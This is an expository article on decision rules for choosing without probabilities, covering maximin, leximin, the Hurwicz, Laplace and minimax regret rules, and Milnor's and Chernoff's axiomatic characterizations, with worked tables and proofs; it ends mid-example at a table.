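# Axioms for maximin and leximin as rules for choosing without probabilities

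## Choosing between acts when no probabilities are known

Maximin and leximin are rules for choosing between options when the chooser knows what each option would lead to in every possible circumstance but has no idea how probable the circumstances are. Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcome. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Much of the work on these rules in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is axiomatic. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, and the economists and philosophers who followed him stated general requirements that a sensible way of choosing might satisfy (the axioms) and worked out which rules satisfy which of them.

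### States, acts and outcomes

Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, introduce the subject with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man making an omelette finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. He must either use the sixth egg or waste it, and he doesn't know whether it is rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
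| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and a good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

In a decision table, each row is an act, each column is a state, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. A state is one way the world might be, complete in every respect that matters to the choice. The states must cover every possibility, and no two can hold at once. Replacing each outcome with a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, turns an act into a list of numbers, one per state, such as (0, 1, 1).

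The theorems assume that the chooser has described the states so that the acts on offer carry no information about which state is the true one. An example from Luce and Raiffa shows how this can fail. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and he chooses salmon because he doubts the kitchen. The waiter then tells him that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he switches to steak because only good restaurants tend to serve snails, so the longer menu is evidence about the cook.

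### Risk, complete ignorance and what lies between

Suppose the man with the eggs is a farmer who knows that, when five eggs out of six are good, the sixth is rotten 0.8% of the time. Decision theorists call this a choice under risk. He can calculate each act's expected utility by multiplying its utility in each state by the probability of that state and adding up the products, then pick the act with the highest total.

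Suppose a city boy takes his place. The five broken eggs were white, but the sixth is speckled brown and oddly large, and he has never handled anything like it. He knows the two possible states but nothing about their probabilities. This is complete ignorance of a narrow kind, because the chooser does know the outcome of every combination of act and state, as Gray spells out in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*.

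Most real choices seem to fall between the farmer's and the boy's. Luce and Raiffa give the case of a quiz contestant who has won $32,000 and must decide whether to try for $64,000. Nobody has attempted the last question before, but he can reason that the sponsor would look bad if it were impossibly hard and would set an awkward precedent if it were easy. There are several proposals for using such limited evidence. Savage would have the contestant answer questions about a series of simple hypothetical bets and revise his answers until they fit a single set of probabilities. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested ruling out only the probability distributions that the evidence excludes and treating the rest as states about which the contestant is completely ignorant, so that the rules for complete ignorance can also be used when ignorance is partial.

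The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anybody is ever completely ignorant in the required sense. He still thinks the case is worth studying because, in his view, every rule for it is terrible, and this helps explain why any minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities. The theorems hold whether or not anyone is ever so ignorant, because they concern only what a person in the boy's position could consistently do.

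### Five rules on one table

The table below gives the utilities of three acts in three states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Maximin scores each act by its lowest utility. A and B score 2 and C scores 0, so A and B tie, and C's utility of 8 in the other two states makes no difference. The mathematician Abraham Wald (1902–1950) brought the rule into statistics. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he adapted it from John von Neumann's theory of games, treating Nature as an opponent who picks the state that is worst for the chooser. (Statisticians usually count losses instead of gains, so they call the rule minimax.) Luce and Raiffa find this picture of Nature often misleading. Nature, unlike a human opponent in a game of pure conflict, has no reason to play that way. They don't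 reject the rule for that reason, since extreme caution may be wise even without an opponent. A choice between (0, 100) and (1, 1) is more awkward for maximin. The rule selects (1, 1), and would still select the safe act if the 1s shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million.

Leximin sorts each act's utilities from worst to best and compares the sorted lists at the first place where they differ. A becomes (2, 2, 9) and B becomes (2, 5, 5). The lists first differ in the second place, where B has 5 and A has 2, so leximin ranks B above A without considering A's 9. C stays last because its worst outcome is 0. Leximin departs from maximin only at ties, so it also chooses (1, 1) over (0, 100). Sorting discards information about which state each utility came from. The protective criterion, a close relative of both rules, keeps that information. It ignores the states in which two acts give the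 same outcome and compares their worst outcomes over the remaining states.

Hurwicz proposed his own rule in a short discussion paper of February 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* recounts. It scores an act by a weighted average of its best and worst utilities:

score = α × best + (1 − α) × worst,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the rule is maximin, and at α = 1 it looks at the best outcome alone, which makes it maximax. (Luce and Raiffa attach α to the worst outcome instead, so formulas in the literature can look reversed.) With α = ½, A scores 5.5, C scores 4 and B scores 3.5. To find one's own α, Luce and Raiffa suggest comparing (0, 1) with a constant act (x, x) and adjusting x until neither seems better; α is then equal to x.

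The Laplace rule treats all states as equally likely and compares the acts' average utilities. C comes first with 5.33, then A with 4.33, then B with 4. The rule is also called the principle of insufficient reason, which Luce and Raiffa trace to Jacob Bernoulli. Their main worry is that the same situation can be described with different lists of states. For example, the probability that an organism stays still is one half if the listed states are "stays still" and "moves", but one third if "moves" is split into "moves left" and "moves right".

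Minimax regret, which Savage suggested in 1951 as an improvement on maximin, picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a state is the gap between its utility there and the highest utility that any available act gives there. In state 2 the best available utility is 8, so A's regret is 6, which is also its largest. B's largest regret is 4 and C's is 2, so the rule ranks C first, B second and A third. If C is removed, the order of A and B reverses, because the best utility in state 2 is now 5 and A's largest regret falls to 3, while B's is still 4. Even an act that nobody would choose can, by being available, change which of the others the rule selects. Luce and Raiffa quote the statistician Herman Chernoff, who thought a dependence of this kind a very serious fault.

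| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | 2 | 2 | 0 | A and B tie, then C |
| Leximin | (2, 2, 9) | (2, 5, 5) | (0, 8, 8) | B, A, C |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4 | A, C, B |
| Laplace | 4.33 | 4 | 5.33 | C, A, B |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 6 | 4 | 2 | C, B, A |

No two of the five rules produce the same ranking. Luce and Raiffa give an example that counts against combining several of them by majority vote. The acts are (2, 12, −3), (5, 5, −1) and (0, 10, −2), and the rules are maximin, the Laplace rule and a Hurwicz rule with a weight of ¼ on the best outcome. When a majority of the rules decides each pair, the first act beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

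### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The rules also differ in how much information the utilities must contain. Utilities are ordinal if they show only how the outcomes rank, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. They are cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them are also meaningful. The chooser can then change only the zero point and the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

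Maximin and leximin need only the order of the outcomes, while the Laplace, minimax regret and Hurwicz rules need cardinal utility. If every 2 in the table of A, B and C is changed to 6 and every 5 to 7, the outcomes keep their order. A is now (6, 6, 9), B is (6, 7, 7) and C is still (0, 8, 8). Maximin still ties A and B, and leximin still ranks B first. The Laplace rule moves C from first to last, with an average of 5.33 against 7 for A and 6.67 for B. Minimax regret also moves C from first to last, and the Hurwicz rule keeps A first but swaps B and C. Maximin and leximin do need a single order for all the outcomes, because they compare what one act gives in one state with what another act gives in a different state.

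The standard source of cardinal utilities is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice between lotteries with known chances. Someone who is indifferent between $65 for certain and an 80% chance of $100 (with nothing otherwise) gives $65 a utility of 0.8, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, remarks that it is a bit odd to require preferences to obey probabilistic axioms when building a theory of choice without probabilities. The requirement is consistent with such a theory, because the chances in a lottery are stipulated, whereas the chances of the states are unknown. Still, a rule that doesn't need the lotteries rests on one fewer assumption.

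### The axioms

Most of the theorems draw on a common stock of axioms. Each has a short statement and an illustration with two states.

| Axiom | Requirement | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | The ranking of acts is complete and transitive, indifference included. | If (0, 3) ties with (1, 1), and (1, 1) ties with (2, 0), then (0, 3) ties with (2, 0). |
| Symmetry | Relabelling states or acts changes nothing. | (0, 1) and (1, 0) tie. |
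| State duplication | Splitting a state into copies with the same outcomes changes nothing. | (6, 2) against (0, 5) comes out like (6, 2, 2, 2) against (0, 5, 5, 5). |
| Strict dominance | An act better in every state ranks higher. | (2, 3) ranks above (1, 2). |
| Weak dominance | An act at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. | (1, 3) ranks above (1, 2) or ties with it. |
| Admissibility | An act at least as good in every state and better in some state ranks strictly higher. | (1, 3) ranks above (1, 2). |
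| Separability | Adding or removing states in which the compared acts give equally good outcomes has no effect. | (4, 3) against (4, 2) comes out like 3 against 2 in the second state alone. |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds all along a convergent sequence of problems does not reverse in the limit. | If (1/n, 3) ranks above (0, 4) for every whole number n, then (0, 4) does not rank above (0, 3). |
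| Convexity | The average of two equally ranked acts ranks at least as high as either. | If (0, 1) and (1, 0) tie, then (½, ½) ranks at least as high as they do. |
| Ordinality | Only the order of outcomes from better to worse matters, and the size of the gaps does not. | (1, 4) against (2, 3) comes out like (1, 100) against (2, 3). |
| Weak pessimism | The chooser does not always favour the act with the best possible outcome. | In at least one choice of this kind, the chooser takes (2, 2) over (0, 3). |

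Symmetry and state duplication are the two axioms that express ignorance. A farmer who thinks rotten eggs are rare has no reason to treat the two states alike, so he would reject symmetry. State duplication goes further, and Maskin thinks it captures complete ignorance better than any other axiom. The Laplace rule fails it on the illustration in the table, which comes from Luce and Raiffa. With two states, (6, 2) has a higher average than (0, 5), 4 against 2.5. When the second state is split into three copies, (0, 5, 5, 5) has a higher average than (6, 2, 2, 2), 3.75 against 3. A defender of the Laplace rule would say that the split state really is three possibilities. One can reply that anyone who gives it three times the weight of the other state is claiming to know something about how likely it is.

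The dominance axioms differ only when one act is better in some states and equal in the rest. Strict and weak dominance both allow (1, 3) and (1, 2) to rank equally, as they do under maximin, but admissibility does not. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* notes that admissibility cannot be combined with ordering, symmetry and state duplication, even though it seems only slightly stronger than the other dominance axioms.

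Maximin also violates separability, as A and B show. Both acts give 2 in state 1, so that state cannot be a reason to prefer either of them. Yet maximin ties the two acts when state 1 is included, but ranks B, now (5, 5), above A, now (2, 9), when state 1 is removed. Leximin ranks B above A in both cases.

Some theorems concern a complete ranking of acts, and others concern only which acts the chooser may pick from each menu. Maskin connects the two by imposing two consistency conditions on choices from different menus, which together guarantee that the choices follow a single ordering.

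### What a characterization theorem can show

A characterization theorem consists of a list of axioms and a proof that only one rule satisfies them all. Such axioms can help someone choose a rule. Suppose somebody has decided to use a Hurwicz rule but has not settled on α. Luce and Raiffa consider the acts (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which both score α, and their average (½, ½, 0), which scores α/2. If α is above zero, the average ranks below the two original acts, which convexity forbids. So maximin, where α = 0, is the only Hurwicz rule that satisfies convexity.

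This doesn't establish that maximin is the right choice, because convexity is open to dispute. One can read the average as tossing a coin between the two acts. The toss will end in one act or the other, so if the chooser ranks them equally, it is hard to see how tossing could be worse. Luce and Raiffa imagine Hurwicz answering that an optimist likes each act for the large prize he can look forward to, and that the coin toss weakens that anticipation. They find the answer weak. Someone who finds it strong can accept the mathematics, reject convexity and keep a positive α. The calculation rules out having both convexity and a positive α, but deciding which to give up takes a separate argument.

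The axiomatizations of maximin and leximin are representation theorems. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) describe such theorems as "no more than equivalence results", but propose several ways they can be useful. Because the axioms are equivalent to the rule, they support it if they are more obviously right than the rule itself. But if the rule gives an answer that nobody can accept, such as choosing a sure 0.00001 over a chance of a million, then at least one of the axioms must be less plausible than it looked.

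A good objection to one axiom does not always refute the rule, since a rule can have several characterizations. Maskin lists three for the Laplace rule, by Chernoff, Milnor and himself. Chernoff's and Milnor's both use column linearity, the axiom that adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state does not change how the acts compare. The rationale is that a $10 bonus received in state 3 whatever one does is no reason to act differently. Maximin violates this axiom, and its defenders may well reject it. But Maskin derives the Laplace rule without it, from axioms that include separability, continuity and admissibility.

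## 1951–1954: Milnor's axioms for games against nature

John Milnor had just finished his undergraduate degree and was starting doctoral work on knots when he wrote *Games Against Nature*, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* recounts. The paper began as a 1951 research memorandum for the RAND Corporation and was published in 1954 in *Decision Processes*, a volume that grew out of a summer seminar on the subject in Santa Monica. Suppes (1955), in a review also titled *Decision Processes*, called it the most substantial article in the volume's part on individual and social choice. Hurwicz had already published a characterization of his own, with axioms that he credited to a discussion paper by Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism*. Milnor drew up a single list of ten axioms and used it to compare four rules: the Laplace rule, maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret.

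In Milnor's game, the player picks a row of a utility table, and nature, which has no stake in the result, picks the column. The usual argument for maximin applies to games of pure conflict. Luce and Raiffa describe it as circular in a good sense, because maximin and an opponent's effort to keep the player's payoff low are good replies to each other. An indifferent nature makes no such effort, so any case for maximin needs another basis, which Milnor looked for in the axioms. He defined a rule as a procedure that ranks all the rows of any finite table.

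### The ten axioms

In the table below, u and v are two rows, u ≻ v means that u ranks strictly above v, and u ∼ v means that they tie.

| Axiom | Formal statement | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ordering | The ranking of the rows is complete and transitive. | The chooser can compare any two acts, and the comparisons fit together. |
| 2. Symmetry | Permuting rows or columns leaves each act's place in the ranking unchanged. | Names of acts and states carry no information. |
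| 3. Strict dominance | If u is greater than v in every column, then u ≻ v. | An act that is better whatever happens is better. |
| 4. Continuity | If a sequence of tables converges entry by entry, and u ≻ v in every table of the sequence, then v ≻ u does not hold in the limit. | Tiny changes in utility cannot flip a strict ranking. |
| 5. Linearity | Replacing every entry x by ax + b, with a > 0, leaves the ranking unchanged. | The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary. |
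| 6. Row adjunction | Adding a row leaves the ranking of the old rows unchanged. | How two acts compare does not depend on what else is available. |
| 7. Column linearity | Adding a constant to every entry of one column leaves the ranking unchanged. | A bonus that comes with a state, whatever the chooser does, is irrelevant. |
| 8. State duplication | Adding a copy of an existing column leaves the ranking unchanged. | Describing a state more finely is irrelevant. |
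| 9. Convexity | If u ∼ v, then v does not rank above ½u + ½v. | Averaging two equally ranked acts does no harm. |
| 10. Special row adjunction | Adding a row that some old row weakly dominates leaves the ranking of the old rows unchanged. | An act that nobody needs cannot affect the others. |

Linearity asks for less than ordinality, because it covers only the changes of zero point and unit that cardinal utility allows.

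Luce and Raiffa give an example of behaviour that row adjunction forbids. A doctor has to say whether a patient is tubercular, and he decides that the patient is. A nurse reminds him that he may also record himself as undecided, and he replies that in that case the patient is not tubercular. He doesn't choose the extra option, but being reminded of it reverses his choice between the other two.

Special row adjunction is a weaker axiom for anyone who finds row adjunction too demanding. The wording in the table is Luce and Raiffa's. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, use a version that covers more cases. Theirs applies whenever, in each state, some old act does at least as well as the new one, even if it is a different old act in each state. Suppose the menu is (0, 4) and (4, 0) and the new act is (3, 3). Neither old act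 dominates (3, 3), but in each state one of them does better, so on their version adding (3, 3) must not change how (0, 4) and (4, 0) compare.

### Which rules satisfy which axioms

Milnor summarized his results in a table, which Luce and Raiffa reprint. In the version below, "defining" marks the axioms that together characterize a rule, and "holds" marks other axioms the rule satisfies.

| Axiom | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
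| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Symmetry | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Strict dominance | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Continuity | holds | defining | defining | defining |
| Linearity | holds | holds | defining | holds |
| Row adjunction | defining | defining | defining | fails |
| Column linearity | defining | fails | fails | defining |
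| State duplication | fails | defining | defining | defining |
| Convexity | holds | defining | fails | defining |
| Special row adjunction | holds | holds | holds | defining |

Every rule fails at least one axiom. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule share six defining axioms: ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, continuity, row adjunction and state duplication. Adding convexity to these gives maximin, while adding linearity instead gives the Hurwicz family without fixing the value of α.

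### The maximin theorem

It is easy to prove one direction of the theorem, that maximin satisfies all seven axioms. Most of them are immediate, and convexity holds because if two acts both have m as their worst outcome, their average is at least m in every state.

The other direction is that no other rule satisfies all seven. Puppe and Schlag divide Milnor's proof of this into three steps. The first two establish that acts with the same worst outcome and the same best outcome must tie, a result that Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow later made the centre of their own theory. Convexity enters only in the third step, which uses three acts. Maskin reproduces them:

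| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | m | m | M |
| E | m | M | m |
| F | m | (m + M)/2 | (m + M)/2 |

Here m is smaller than M. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Swapping states 2 and 3 turns D into E, so by symmetry D and E tie.
2. F is the average of D and E, so by convexity F ranks at least as high as D.
3. F has worst outcome m and best outcome (m + M)/2. Only these two numbers matter, so F ties with (m, m, (m + M)/2). This act looks like D, except that its best outcome is only half as far above m. Halving that distance has therefore not lowered the act's rank.
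4. The same reasoning applies to the new act, and to the one after it. If m = 0 and M = 8, then (0, 0, 8) ranks no higher than (0, 0, 4), which ranks no higher than (0, 0, 2), then (0, 0, 1), and so on.
5. These acts converge to (m, m, m). Continuity, as Milnor states it, concerns strict rankings, so add 1/k to every entry of the kth act in the sequence. By strict dominance the raised act ranks strictly above D, and the raised acts still converge to (m, m, m). So D does not rank above (m, m, m).
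6. D also can't rank below (m, m, m), because it is at least as good in every state, and strict dominance and continuity together imply weak dominance, as Maskin notes. So D ties with (m, m, m).

Every act therefore ties with a constant act that gives its worst outcome in every state. Strict dominance ranks constant acts by the size of their payoffs, and the result is maximin. The proof needs row adjunction throughout because it uses acts that may not be on the chooser's original menu. The axiom lets the proof add these acts without changing the ranking of the original ones.

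None of the seven axioms refers to pessimism. In the theorem, maximin comes from combining convexity with state duplication, neither of which is especially cautious by itself. Convexity alone is not enough, because the Laplace rule also satisfies it. On that rule D, E and F all tie because they have the same average, but step 3 fails. F gives the middling outcome in two states out of three, whereas (m, m, (m + M)/2) gives it in only one, so someone who counts states will think F better. State duplication removes this difference.

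### Convexity and the coin toss

The derivation of the Hurwicz rule also starts from the fact that only m and M matter. Let α be the number for which (0, 1) ties with the constant act (α, α). Strict dominance and continuity ensure that α exists and lies between 0 and 1. By linearity, multiplying every entry by M − m and adding m preserves the tie, so (m, M) ties with a constant act worth αM + (1 − α)m, which is the Hurwicz score.

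This argument leaves α undetermined. Adding convexity sets it to zero, the only value at which a Hurwicz rule satisfies that axiom. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives nine axioms for maximin. Maximax, at the other end of the Hurwicz family, satisfies all of them except convexity and a technical condition about when a rule may select nothing. Maximin can also be derived without convexity, but in Milnor's derivation convexity is the only axiom that separates maximin from rules that give the best outcome some weight.

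The convexity axiom is usually defended with a coin toss, and Luce and Raiffa strongly favoured it for that reason. They imagine Hurwicz replying, perhaps facetiously, that he wouldn't mind being forced back to maximin, since he had started there and added the optimism index only to satisfy people who found maximin too pessimistic. His serious objection, as they imagine it, is that convexity is not basic enough to be an axiom, though he might accept it as a consequence of something more basic.

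The coin-toss defence also seems to prove too much. If the chooser shouldn't mind the toss because it will end in one of two acts she ranks equally, then for the same reason she shouldn't rank the toss *higher* than those acts. Someone convinced by the defence should therefore rank all three equally, but no rule that satisfies the six shared axioms can always do this. Such a rule would satisfy convexity, so by Milnor's theorem it would have to be maximin, but maximin gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a score of 0 and their average, (½, ½), a score of ½.

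A defender of maximin therefore needs a reason why tossing a coin might be an improvement, and the natural one is hedging. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, discusses an urn with black and white balls in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. A bet on either colour might be hopeless. But if a fair coin picks the colour, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the proportions. A person who dislikes unknown chances could reasonably prefer this known one. Some writers call convexity "ambiguity aversion" for this reason, though Puppe and Schlag avoid the phrase because they know of no formal definition of it.

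In Sinn's account, real players don't see it this way. They typically offer more for a bet on an urn known to be half black and half white than for a bet on the unknown urn, which looks like ambiguity aversion. Yet they typically offer no more for the unknown urn when the coin is added. Howard Raiffa used the coin to persuade such players that they had made a mistake, since the coin version gives the same even chance as the half-and-half urn. Sinn gives no figures, so his account is weak evidence about how common the attitude is, but it does suggest that people have to learn the hedging argument.

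Hedging also depends on when the chooser evaluates the act. Before the toss, a maximin chooser values the coin version at ½. After the coin lands, but before anyone draws a ball, she holds a plain bet on one colour, which she values at 0, so she would give up something to toss again. This is tolerable if she must commit in advance, so the case for convexity is much stronger for a chooser who is bound by the toss than for one who isn't.

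### Column linearity and the Laplace rule

Maximin selects (1, 1) over (0, 3), because the worst outcome of the first act is 1 and that of the second is 0. Adding 5 to both acts in state 1 turns them into (6, 1) and (5, 3), and maximin then selects the second act, because its worst outcome is 3 and that of the first is 1. The choice reverses even though the chooser gets the extra 5 in state 1 with either act. This happens because the second act originally did worst in state 1, but after the addition both acts do worst in state 2, where the second act has the better outcome.

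The Hurwicz rule can also reverse its choice. It switches from the first act to the second when α is below ⅓, as maximin does, and from the second to the first when α is above ⅔. Values in between pass this test but fail on other tables. Leximin also reverses here because the two acts' worst outcomes differ, so its tie-breaking step never applies.

Luce and Raiffa thought column linearity less compelling than an axiom that implies it, proposed by the statistician Herman Rubin. Suppose the chooser will face a real problem with probability p, and otherwise a sham problem in which the payoff depends on the state but not on her act. Under Rubin's axiom, if she has to choose before learning which problem she faces, she should choose whatever is best in the real one, because her choice makes no difference in the sham one.

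They also give an argument against Rubin's axiom. Suppose a mildly pessimistic chooser, who leans towards expecting the less desirable state, faces the acts (0, −9) and (−10, 0). State 1 looks less desirable because of the −10, so the chooser takes the first act. Now suppose this problem is mixed half and half with a sham one, in which both acts pay 1,000 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The acts become (500, −4.5) and (495, 0). State 2 is now the less desirable one, so the same chooser switches to the second act, and Rubin's axiom forbids that switch.

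They reply that this style of pessimism can be trusted only within limits, since it would also recommend (100, 0) over (500, −0.01). They suspect that most people could be talked into either act in the mixed problem, but will accept Rubin's axiom once they know of it and take the first act. This is a fair objection to applying mild pessimism mechanically, but it won't move a committed user of maximin, who already prefers (100, 0) to (500, −0.01).

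Column linearity and symmetry together imply that moving utility between states never changes an act's rank. Suppose we move an amount t of utility from the second state to the first, so that (u₁, u₂, u₃) becomes (u₁ + t, u₂ − t, u₃). We can compare the two acts by subtracting u₁ from the first column, u₂ − t from the second and u₃ from the third. This leaves (0, t, 0) and (t, 0, 0), which tie by symmetry. A series of such moves can turn any act into one that gives its average utility in every state, and strict dominance then ranks these constant acts by their averages. This is enough to prove Milnor's theorem that the Laplace rule is the only one satisfying ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, row adjunction and column linearity. The argument does not use continuity or convexity.

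### Chernoff's route to the same rule

Chernoff also characterized the Laplace rule, but he asked less of a rule than Milnor did. His kind of rule picks out a set of optimal acts from each menu and need not rank the rest. In place of ordering and row adjunction he has two conditions on how choices from different menus fit together. In Maskin's statement of the theorem, an act that is optimal in a large menu must remain optimal in any smaller menu that contains it, and an optimal act can lose that status when the menu grows only if at least one of the new acts is optimal. His other axioms are these:

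- an act at least as good in every state as some optimal act is optimal too;
- admissibility, so that no optimal act is weakly dominated;
- column linearity;
- convexity;
- symmetry.

Luce and Raiffa use Rubin's axiom instead of column linearity and add symmetry last, which makes the structure easier to see. Without symmetry, the axioms (together with the trivial requirement that every menu has an optimal act) imply that the states can be given fixed probabilities under which every optimal act has the highest expected utility. None of these axioms is about ignorance, and the farmer with his eggs could accept them all. But a chooser who accepts them must already act as if she had probabilities, and symmetry then makes those probabilities equal. Anyone who thinks that choice without probabilities is a real alternative therefore has to reject an axiom other than symmetry, and column linearity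 is the obvious candidate.

Chernoff needs convexity for this result and Milnor doesn't because, as Luce and Raiffa explain, Milnor's ordering and row adjunction are stronger than Chernoff's two conditions. With a complete ranking that doesn't depend on the menu, new acts must leave either all of the old optimal acts optimal or none of them. Luce and Raiffa found this a little too stringent. In their example, a chooser regards (0, 4, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 4) as equally good and best. Then (4, 0, 0.1, 4) becomes available. It weakly dominates the second act, so by admissibility that act is no longer optimal. By the all-or-none principle, the first act can't stay optimal either, although one might well want to keep it.

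All three acts in the example have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Luce and Raiffa suggest removing weakly dominated acts to make maximin satisfy admissibility. The repaired rule keeps the first and third acts and drops the second. But if we read its choices from pairs as a ranking, the first act ties with each of the other two while the third ranks above the second. Indifference is then no longer transitive, so the repaired rule violates ordering.

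Refining maximin to satisfy admissibility also violates continuity. Maximin ranks (1/n, 3) above (0, 4) for every n. As n grows, the first act approaches (0, 3), which admissibility ranks below (0, 4). Milnor's list contains strict dominance instead of admissibility because maximin could not have satisfied both admissibility and continuity.

Sinn complains that both Chernoff's axioms and Milnor's are technical and not very appealing, and derives equal probabilities from ordering and the independence axiom of expected utility theory. His version of independence says that if two lotteries give the same chance of a shared prize and differ only in the other prize, they must rank in the same order as the differing prizes. If an act gives r₁, r₂ and r₃ in three states, rotating the outcomes produces two further acts, (r₃, r₁, r₂) and (r₂, r₃, r₁). Someone completely ignorant of the states must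 rank all three equally. If a random device picks one of the three acts, each with a chance of one third, then by independence the resulting lottery ties with the original act. Whatever the state turns out to be, this lottery yields each of r₁, r₂ and r₃ with a known chance of one third, so the original act is worth the same as an even lottery over its outcomes.

The argument is shorter than Chernoff's and does not require numerical utilities. It repeats the coin-toss argument with exact indifference in place of convexity, so it shares the drawback that the resulting rule depends on how finely the chooser divides the states.

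### Why no rule satisfies the whole list

Milnor's theorem about the Laplace rule already settles the matter. Any rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strict dominance, row adjunction and column linearity is the Laplace rule, and the Laplace rule fails state duplication. The clash can also be shown directly, with small numbers:

1. With two states, (3, 0) ties with (1.5, 1.5), because moving 1.5 from one state to the other changes nothing.
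2. Split the second state in two. By state duplication, (3, 0, 0) ties with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5).
3. With three states, (3, 0, 0) also ties with (1, 1, 1), because moving 1 from the first state to each of the others changes nothing.
4. By ordering, (1, 1, 1) ties with (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which contradicts strict dominance.

The argument does not use continuity, linearity or convexity, so dropping them would not help. Each of the four rules avoids the conflict by violating an axiom that the argument does use. The Laplace rule violates state duplication, maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate column linearity, and minimax regret violates row adjunction. Leximin is not in Milnor's table, but it would satisfy fewer of his axioms than maximin does. Mosquera and colleagues point out that it violates state duplication and continuity even when the number of states is finite.

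Luce and Raiffa consider a compromise for people who like both the Laplace rule and state duplication, which is to delete every repeated column before comparing averages. If the acts are (6, 1, 1) and (0, 5, 5), the third column repeats the second and is deleted, and the first act wins by 3.5 to 2.5. Adding the act (0, 1, 0) makes the second and third columns differ, so both stay, and (0, 5, 5) wins by 3.33 to 2.67. The compromise therefore violates row adjunction, and even special row adjunction, because (0, 5, 5) weakly dominates the added act.

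So at least one axiom has to be dropped. Luce and Raiffa name Rubin's axiom, and with it column linearity, as one candidate. Dropping these leaves the Hurwicz family, and adding convexity narrows it to maximin. They do not claim that this is the only reasonable choice, and it depends on accepting state duplication as part of what ignorance means. They also report the view that almost nobody is ever ignorant in that sense. Someone who holds that view can keep column linearity and drop state duplication instead, and then has no reason to end up with maximin.

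### Minimax regret and independence

Minimax regret satisfies both column linearity and state duplication, and Milnor's characterization of it uses column linearity. Suppose the acts are (0, 100) and (1, 1). Column linearity allows us to subtract 1 from the first column and 100 from the second, so that the highest entry in each is 0. The acts become (−1, 0) and (0, −99), and each entry is now the negative of a regret. Choosing the act with the best worst entry in this new table is the same as choosing the act with the smallest maximum regret, so the proof can then follow the one for maximin. The acts it adds need never exceed 0 in any column, so special row adjunction, in Puppe and Schlag's broader version, is enough.

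The two cautious rules therefore differ on exactly two rows of Milnor's table, column linearity and row adjunction. Stoye (2011) compares them in a setting closer to statistics, where each possible model of the world generates known chances but nobody has probabilities for the models. He finds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is the one that selects minimax regret over maximin. Puppe and Schlag likewise replace column linearity with an independence axiom in Milnor's theorem, because they think column linearity has little intuitive appeal. Under their axiom, which is essentially Rubin's, mixing every act on the menu with the same fixed prospect, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking unchanged.

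For example, on a menu of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two acts tie under both maximin and minimax regret. Mixing each act half and half with (1, 0) gives the menu (1, 0) and (½, ½), and independence requires these to tie as well. Maximin violates the axiom because it ranks (½, ½) higher. Under minimax regret the acts still tie, since each has a largest regret of ½.

But when all three acts are on one menu, the largest regrets are 1, 1 and ½, so minimax regret also favours (½, ½). It can satisfy independence and still reward hedging only because its ranking of (1, 0) and (½, ½) changes when (0, 1) is available. Row adjunction would rule out such changes, but together with column linearity it would lead to the Laplace rule. A cautious chooser who accepts Milnor's other axioms therefore has to accept one of two oddities. Her choice may change because of a bonus she can't influence, if she uses maximin,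 or because of an act she doesn't want, if she uses minimax regret.

Chernoff had two other complaints about minimax regret besides the second oddity. He doubted that differences in utility measure regret, since it's unclear that falling from 5 to 3 is as regrettable as falling from 11 to 9. He also observed that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large one in another. Suppose the menu is (1, 0), (0, 50) and (100, −200). The largest regrets are 99, 100 and 250, so the rule selects (1, 0). Its advantage of 1 over (0, 50) in the first state outweighs its disadvantage of 50 in the second, and would still do so if the 1 were 0.001.

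Luce and Raiffa show that calculating regrets separately for each pair of acts, which is meant to stop unwanted acts from interfering, fails on the following table.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| K | 5 | 2 | 10 |

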